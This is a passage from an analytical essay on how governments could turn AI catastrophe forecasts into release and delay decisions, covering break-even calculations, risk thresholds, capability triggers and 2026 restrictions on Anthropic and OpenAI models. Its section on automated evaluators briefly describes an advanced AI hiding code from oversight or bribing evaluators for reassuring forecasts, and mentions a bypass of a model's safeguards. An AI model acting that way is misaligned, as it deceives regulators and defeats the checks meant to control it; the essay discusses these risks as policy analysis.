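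Smaller exercises also lack evidence that forecasts changed what officials did. The Behavioural Insights Team ranked forecasters, including British civil servants, and hoped that a "culture of superforecasting" would help departments avoid predictable crises. The ranking can identify good forecasters, but not whether a department did anything differently. People who have tried to bring forecasting into British ministries also report that officials often don't know which risks to ask about, and that a minister's private office may send back a bare percentage as too technical. These are impressions, and nobody has counted how often either problem occurs.

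Advocates of forecasting still tend to base their case on accuracy. *Collaborative Intelligence* (Turan, Hickman and Barrett, 2024) urged US intelligence to adopt crowd forecasting and quoted the head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, as saying that one percentage point of improvement would be worth tens of billions of dollars. The improvement would be worth that much only if someone acted on the better forecast.

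### Blame, records and settled policy

Suppose the panel puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and an official blocks the model. The company can point to its lost sales, but the official has no way to show that she saved anyone. If she allows the release and people die, an inquiry will find that she had been warned in writing.

Timing may affect which of these she fears more. The company will complain next week, while a catastrophe might come years later, when she has changed jobs. Her career also gives her little reason to treat 10 million deaths as 10,000 times worse than 1,000, because she can lose her job over either.

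Putting a number on record makes an official easier to blame. Friedman and colleagues describe the suspicion that analysts like vague language because they can reinterpret it after the event. One of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees thought that middle managers would fear forecasts because scoring "would create accounts of where they were inaccurate". If a catastrophe happens, an official who wrote "a serious possibility" can say that she foresaw it, while one who wrote "1%" will look wrong, even though one event can't refute a 1% forecast.

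An official may also choose whichever estimate supports a decision she has already made. In one tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity at 2.13%, while experts put it at 12%. A department that has promised quick approvals can cite the lower figure, and one that wants a ban can cite the higher. These incentives are plausible, but no experiment has measured how strongly they affect officials who decide on AI.

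### Remedies, tested and untested

Some experimental evidence suggests that presentation affects how people respond to new evidence. In a separate task about temperatures, Vivalt and Coville found that participants moved further towards new evidence when they saw more detail about its spread. In a follow-up with 877 people online, participants responded more sensibly to sample sizes than to equivalent margins of error. Giving sample sizes could backfire with AI forecasts, because a minister who hears that 272 experts took part may think the estimate is precise, even though a large panel can share the same error.

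Vivalt and Coville also cite trials in which group discussion, decision aids, summaries of many studies and training in statistics had some success in improving how policy professionals used evidence. In experiments by Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, reported in *How Research Affects Policy*, Brazilian municipal policymakers were willing to pay to learn research findings. But these trials concerned programmes with measurable results, such as letters reminding people to pay tax.

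Asking officials for a private estimate before the briefing shows how far the forecast moved them, and it could also limit anchoring on an AI system's number. Every participant in Vivalt and Coville's experiment gave such an estimate, so there was no comparison group to show whether it helped.

Another proposal is to require analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement. Samotin and colleagues found that 60% of their interviewees supported this, partly because it would make it harder to pick only convenient estimates. Opponents expected analysts to treat it as a formality. In the RAND paper *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) prefer to fit forecasts into methods that analysts already use, such as scenario planning. That would be less work for a busy office, but it wouldn't remove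 analysts' fear of being scored.

Ciocca and colleagues recommend letting policymakers submit the questions, with an editor to remove bias and ambiguity. An official who asked whether six more months of testing would reduce the risk has a reason to read the answer. Nobody has tested this recommendation, but a government could do so cheaply by letting half its departments write their own questions and comparing how many briefings cite the forecasts in each half. The American market's forecasts were cited about twice a year, so an improvement should be easy to see.

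## From a probability to a decision to delay or restrict

Suppose a minister trusts a forecast enough to act on it and wants to know whether it justifies holding back a new AI model for six months. Call the probability of catastrophe p₁ if the developer releases the model now and p₂ if it waits. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe and C the cost of the delay, both in dollars. The expected loss is p₁L from releasing now and p₂L + C from waiting, so she should wait if

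(p₁ − p₂) × L > C

Dividing both sides by L gives the break-even point. A delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability by more than C/L. Suppose the catastrophe would kill 10 million people and she values each life at $10 million, a little below the figures US agencies use to assess safety rules. The loss is then $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world produces in a year. If the delay costs $100 billion, it has to lower the probability by more than 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000, to be worthwhile.

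The rule depends on the difference between the two forecasts, so a high total risk doesn't by itself justify a delay. Suppose model A carries a 5% risk now and 4.99% in six months, because its danger comes from a flaw that nobody knows how to fix. Model B carries a 0.3% risk now and 0.1% in six months, because its developer is about to finish a better safeguard. Delaying A is worth $10 billion and delaying B is worth $200 billion. If either delay would cost $100 billion, the minister should delay B but not A, although A is far more dangerous. She may well want to ban A, but that decision would require a separate pair of forecasts.

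Most estimates that reach officials are of total risk, such as the tournament medians for AI catastrophe by 2100, and respondents to the national security survey said how much total risk they would accept. To estimate how much a delay would reduce the risk, an official can ask forecasters what share of it the delay would remove. If the total risk is 1% and the delay removes a fifth of it, the risk falls by 0.2 percentage points.

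She also needs an estimate of the loss, and a threshold such as "at least 1,000 deaths" doesn't supply one. If every event that met the threshold killed 1,000 people, a fall of 0.2 points would be worth $20 million. If one event in ten killed 10 million people and the rest killed 1,000, the average would be about a million deaths and the same fall would be worth $20 billion. A panel that estimates the probability should therefore also estimate how many people would die.

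### When a tenfold error matters

The table shows the smallest fall in probability that justifies a delay, at $10 million a life.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Delay costs $1 billion | Delay costs $10 billion | Delay costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 | never worthwhile |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
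| 800 million (10% of humanity) | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 80,000 |

The official who expected a delay to cut the risk from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 2,500 was estimating a fall of 1 in 10,000. For an event that would kill 10 million people, the break-even fall is 1 in 5,000 if the delay costs $20 billion, so she should allow the release. But if her estimate is ten times too low, she should delay. If the delay costs only $500 million, the break-even fall is 1 in 200,000, and she should delay even if her estimate is ten times too high.

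She can do this calculation before convening a panel, and then ask only whether the fall is above or below the break-even point.

Errors in the other inputs matter just as much. Using the Forecasting Research Institute's rate of $2.2 million per death, for example, would raise the break-even fall in the original example from 0.1 to 0.45 percentage points. The cost of delay is also hard to estimate. Anthropic's latest valuation had topped $900 billion by June 2026, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), so $100 billion seems high as the cost of holding back one of its models for a few weeks, but it could easily be too low for a pause across the whole industry.

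Delay can cause deaths as well as financial losses. If waiting six months for a model delayed a drug that would have saved 20,000 people, those deaths would add $200 billion to the cost of the delay, at $10 million a life. The total would rise from $100 billion to $300 billion, and the break-even would rise to 0.3 points. The official should count only the deaths that the delay would cause, which are fewer than all the deaths the model might eventually prevent, because researchers can keep working with existing models in the meantime.

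A delay may also increase the risk of catastrophe. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which went offline in June, weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies. The estimate of p₂ should include that kind of harm. If attackers gain more from the delay than defenders do, p₂ can exceed p₁, and the delay would be a mistake even if it had no other drawbacks.

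### What waiting could reveal

So far the minister has been choosing when to release the model. If safety tests are still running, she could also wait for the results and then decide whether to release it at all. Take the earlier panel that puts the risk at 1% and expects six weeks of tests to move its estimate to either 0.2% or 5%. If q is the chance of the bad result, then

q × 5% + (1 − q) × 0.2% = 1%

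and q is one in six.

Suppose the catastrophe would kill 10 million people and permanently blocking the model would cost $2 trillion. At a 1% probability of catastrophe, the expected loss from release is $1 trillion, so without the tests she would release the model. At 5%, the expected loss is $5 trillion, so after a bad result she would block it, for a net saving of $3 trillion. The chance of a bad result is one in six, so the tests are worth $500 billion. She should wait for them if the six-week delay would cost less than that.

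The tests have this value only because they can change her decision. If blocking the model cost $6 trillion, she would release it after either result, and if it cost $100 billion, she would block it after either result. In both cases she would gain nothing by waiting for them.

Forecasters also need to know what she plans to do with the results. If she will release only after a good result, the probability of catastrophe falls from 1% to about 0.17%, which is five-sixths of 0.2%. If she will release whatever the result, it stays at 1%. If the question mentions only "a six-week delay", forecasters have to guess which plan she has.

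On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the main training of a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said the company could wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress.

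### Forecasts of what a policy would achieve

In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop to forecast the effects of possible AI policies. About 20 professional forecasters and specialists took part, and an average of five or six answered each question.

Some questions concerned AI agents that repeatedly improve the software through which they act. The median forecast was a 90% chance of such self-improvement if models had unrestricted access to their own programming interfaces, which let software send requests to a model. The forecast was 67% if that access was restricted, and 60% if the United States also made it illegal to publish the most powerful models for anyone to download. Metaculus concluded that restricting access could have a large effect.

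The workshop's other answers suggest a much smaller effect. Participants gave a 7% chance that the access restrictions would exist by 2027, and a 5% chance that both policies would. So the publication ban also exists in about five of every seven futures with the access restrictions. The chance of self-improvement averages 67% across all seven, which means it must be about 85% in the two with access restrictions alone. On these figures, the restrictions alone would lower the chance of self-improvement by about 5 points instead of 23. This is only a rough calculation, because medians from a few people needn't be consistent, but it shows how the effect of one policy can be mistakenly attributed to another.

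A lower probability of self-improvement must also be converted into a lower probability of mass death. The workshop's median forecast was a 2% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2030. If every such catastrophe required self-improvement and the risk fell in proportion, a 23-point reduction in the probability of self-improvement would lower that 2% by about 0.5 points, and a 5-point reduction would lower it by about 0.1. With 800 million lives at stake, even the smaller reduction would be worth nearly $9 trillion. This result depends mostly on the assumption of proportionality, which nobody at the workshop was asked about.

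Policies can have side effects too. The participants put the chance of more than ten developers working at the frontier in 2030 at 51% without limits on computing power and 68% with them. The second figure is higher because the leaders could no longer pull ahead by using more chips. More competitors could make the race more dangerous, although the group that discussed this thought the slower progress would matter more. Metaculus describes the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience", meaning that new arguments could easily change them.

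The Forecasting Research Institute later studied biological risks. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, its forecasts suggested that a set of measures, including screening synthetic DNA orders and adding safeguards to AI models, could bring the risk almost back to its baseline. This result is closer to what an official needs because it concerns the harm itself, but it covers several measures together, so a department that can impose only one would need a separate forecast.

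Officials rarely have time to sort through many such forecasts. Swift Centre's *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes an official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. The centre, which produces forecasts, ran a competition to turn predictions about five AI scenarios into short policy papers. For a release decision, the most useful line in such a paper would be the probability with and without the policy.

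### Risk thresholds and capability triggers

A risk threshold replaces the cost-benefit calculation with a fixed limit, such as no release if the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1 in 10,000. Companies know the limit in advance, and officials can't quietly relax it for a favoured firm. But a limit on total risk matches the break-even rule only if it equals C/(fL), where f is the share of the risk that a delay removes, so no single limit suits every case. In the $100 billion example, the right limit is 0.1% if a delay removes all the risk, 0.5% if it removes a fifth and 10% if it removes a hundredth.

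The main objection to thresholds is that the estimates are too unreliable to support them, since a different panel or pooling rule can move an estimate across the limit. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) adds that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether someone has crossed it, can block joint action, as it has in climate negotiations.

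A threshold can also keep a risk off the agenda. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. The superforecasters' estimate for human extinction from AI is equivalent to about 1 in 20,000 a year, well above the probability cutoff, but most of the risk they had in mind is more than two years away.

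Many AI developers instead use capability triggers, in the form of "if-then commitments". If tests show that a model has a specified dangerous ability, the developer must take specified precautions. An official can then act on a test result without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. Whoever sets the trigger still has to judge which abilities are dangerous enough to matter, so someone still estimates the risk, but at an earlier stage, where fewer people may examine the estimate. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers' published triggers differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm when a model has crossed one.

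Governments can also prepare without relying on a probability estimate. Mengesha and colleagues propose rating each government power, such as the ability to contain a deployed model, against a wide range of crises. A government could then choose the powers that help in many futures without doing much harm, those that nothing else can replace, or those needed in the worst cases. In a small pilot, most of these selection rules ranked the powers in nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries at the top. When the researchers counted only the scenarios in which a power could stop the crisis outright, containing a deployed model came first, at 32% of scenarios, and mobilising institutions fell to 4%. They had rated only 13 of 65 powers, and they treat the ranking as tentative.

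Focusing on the worst case works better for preparation than for deciding whether to release a model. If a minister always avoids the worst outcome she can imagine, she will block every model, because somebody can always describe how it might kill 10 million people. If an adviser then describes how the delay might let a hostile country develop a more dangerous model first, she will have to release it under the same rule. Her decision depends on which scenarios she hears, and she can't weigh one against another without some idea of how likely each is.

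### Regulation triggered by automated forecasts

Capability triggers may also come too late. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, warns that a dangerous change may already have happened in some ability that nobody was measuring. He proposes using AI forecasts as the trigger instead:

1. A government agency or its contractor builds several forecasting systems, called evaluators, on top of leading AI models.
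2. The evaluators get read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading laboratory.
3. Each evaluator independently forecasts dangerous events over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming that the laboratory carries on as planned. It also forecasts more frequent events, such as release dates and test scores, so that the agency can check its accuracy.
4. A rule chosen in advance combines the risks into a headline figure. If this crosses a threshold, the laboratory must pause development while people carry out an audit.
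5. Work resumes once the forecast risk of resuming has fallen for a fixed period.

The questions would be as precise as a betting contract. In one of Abaluck's examples, the evaluators assume that OpenAI opens general access to a future GPT-7 before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. They then forecast whether an incident to which the model contributed substantially will kill at least a million people by 1 June 2029.

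Laboratories would have good reason to worry about their secrets leaking, since an evaluator built on Anthropic's model would be reading OpenAI's code. Abaluck would therefore run the evaluators on secure machines with no outgoing connection. The evaluators would release only their probabilities and, for the regulator, sealed explanations.

A laboratory could hide a worrying result. To deter this, Abaluck suggests regularly auditing what laboratories hand over, with penalties up to the loss of permission to train models and criminal charges. An advanced AI model might also hide code from the evaluators, or offer them something in return for a reassuring forecast. To make this harder, the agency would use evaluators from different developers, keep their identities secret and set off an alarm if it detected any communication. Abaluck concedes that it is probably impossible to stop models from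 ever hiding code, and wants the evaluators to allow for hidden code in their forecasts.

When Abaluck wrote, the best AI forecasters roughly matched the median member of the public and trailed superforecasters, so he wanted the agency to test the AI evaluators against people before relying on them. A month later, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI forecasters had matched superforecasters, which partly addresses his concern. But he expects the evaluators' main advantage to be using a laboratory's private notes to make better forecasts, and the institute's result doesn't show that they can do this.

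Abaluck mentions using the highest of the separate risks as the headline figure, but this could understate the total risk. With a limit of 1%, ten independent risks of 0.9% each would not trigger a pause, although the chance of at least one of them happening is 8.6%.

Frequent forecasts would also produce false alarms. Suppose the true risk is 0.1%, the limit is 1% and an evaluator's log-odds are typically off by 1. About one forecast in a hundred would then exceed the limit. If the evaluator made a forecast every week, with independent errors, it would have a 42% chance of stopping the laboratory needlessly at least once in a year. Requiring the forecast to stay above the limit for several weeks would reduce false alarms but slow the response to real danger.

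The agency would struggle to find out whether an alarm had been false. Once it pauses a laboratory's work, nobody can observe what would have happened if the work had continued, so the agency can never score the evaluators' most important forecasts.

Abaluck leaves the threshold for action to later work. His one clear case for immediate action is a risk of extinction above 10% within a year, which is too high to help with most decisions. If each life is valued at $10 million, a delay that cost $100 billion and removed all the risk would be justified at an extinction risk of about 1 in 800,000. He also acknowledges that officials would ideally know how each response changes the risk, whereas his forecasts show only that some response is needed. In the GPT-7 example, the agency could partly provide this information by asking the same question again with the biological safeguards in place.

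### What governments have done

The US government's main policy on new models, the president's order of 2 June 2026, uses a capability trigger (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Agencies develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and it rules out using its section on covered frontier models to create a mandatory licence.

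Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law when it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), one of the two legal grounds was a regulation covering an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Calling a risk unacceptable implies a limit, but no public account of the letter mentions a number. News Times reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

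Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter lacked specific details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and it argued that other public models could find the same software flaws without a bypass. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, withdrawing Fable 5 barely lowers the risk, however high that risk is. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

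On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to ask for the missing reasoning. They asked what evidence supported the finding of unacceptable risk, whether other models had the same capability and what would persuade the department to lift the restriction (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). An official who had written down p₁, p₂ and the cost of the restriction could have answered most of these questions in a page.

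The government reversed its decision within three weeks. Axios reports that on 26 June the department allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again after evaluating "diversion risks" and finding the safeguards appropriate. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found the original weakness and that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

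An official could easily misread that 99%. It measures how often the filter stops one known technique, and the chance of a catastrophe could be far above or far below 1%. If a technique got through once in a hundred tries and each try was independent, someone who tried a hundred times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. By Anthropic's account, though, a success in this case was of very little use to an attacker.

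Anthropic has since proposed that the industry score such weaknesses on four criteria: how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could discover them. A panel could use these scores as evidence when estimating how likely each stage of an attack is, though the scores themselves wouldn't be probabilities.

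Stan reports that officials handled OpenAI's GPT-5.6 more informally, making a request to the company and planning to approve access customer by customer. The request was reportedly based on similar cybersecurity concerns, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, and OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that by mid-July the administration was choosing which organisations could use the newest models early, although a White House official denied that it approves releases. The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

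The European Union has firmer formal powers. Article 93 of its AI Act, which took effect in August 2026, allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but Article 93 sets no numerical threshold for requesting safety measures and instead requires a "serious and substantiated concern".

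New York and California have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, according to the law firm Pillsbury. California's 2025 law applies to a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish how they assess such risks. The law doesn't set a numerical probability for these risks, and it doesn't let the state block a release.

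### Forecasts of government action

In the survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when the United States, Britain or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance by 2030. The experts gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

The order against Anthropic came two days after the survey closed. It did not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's criteria because Fable 5 had already been on sale for three days. The GPT-5.6 case came closer to meeting them because the government acted before the public release, but the government made a request and the company agreed to it. The institute said it would watch whether events around GPT-5.6 met the criteria.

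Panellists who expected a late restriction had argued that companies' voluntary restraint would replace government action, and that governments tend to regulate models after release. The events of June fit both arguments, but the government had still cut off or limited access to three leading models within two weeks. An official who saw only that the forecast remained unresolved would miss these restrictions.

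The Business Times reports that Amodei now wants Congress to let the government halt development of any model that has become too powerful to contain easily. That would be another capability trigger, and officials would have to decide what "easily" means.
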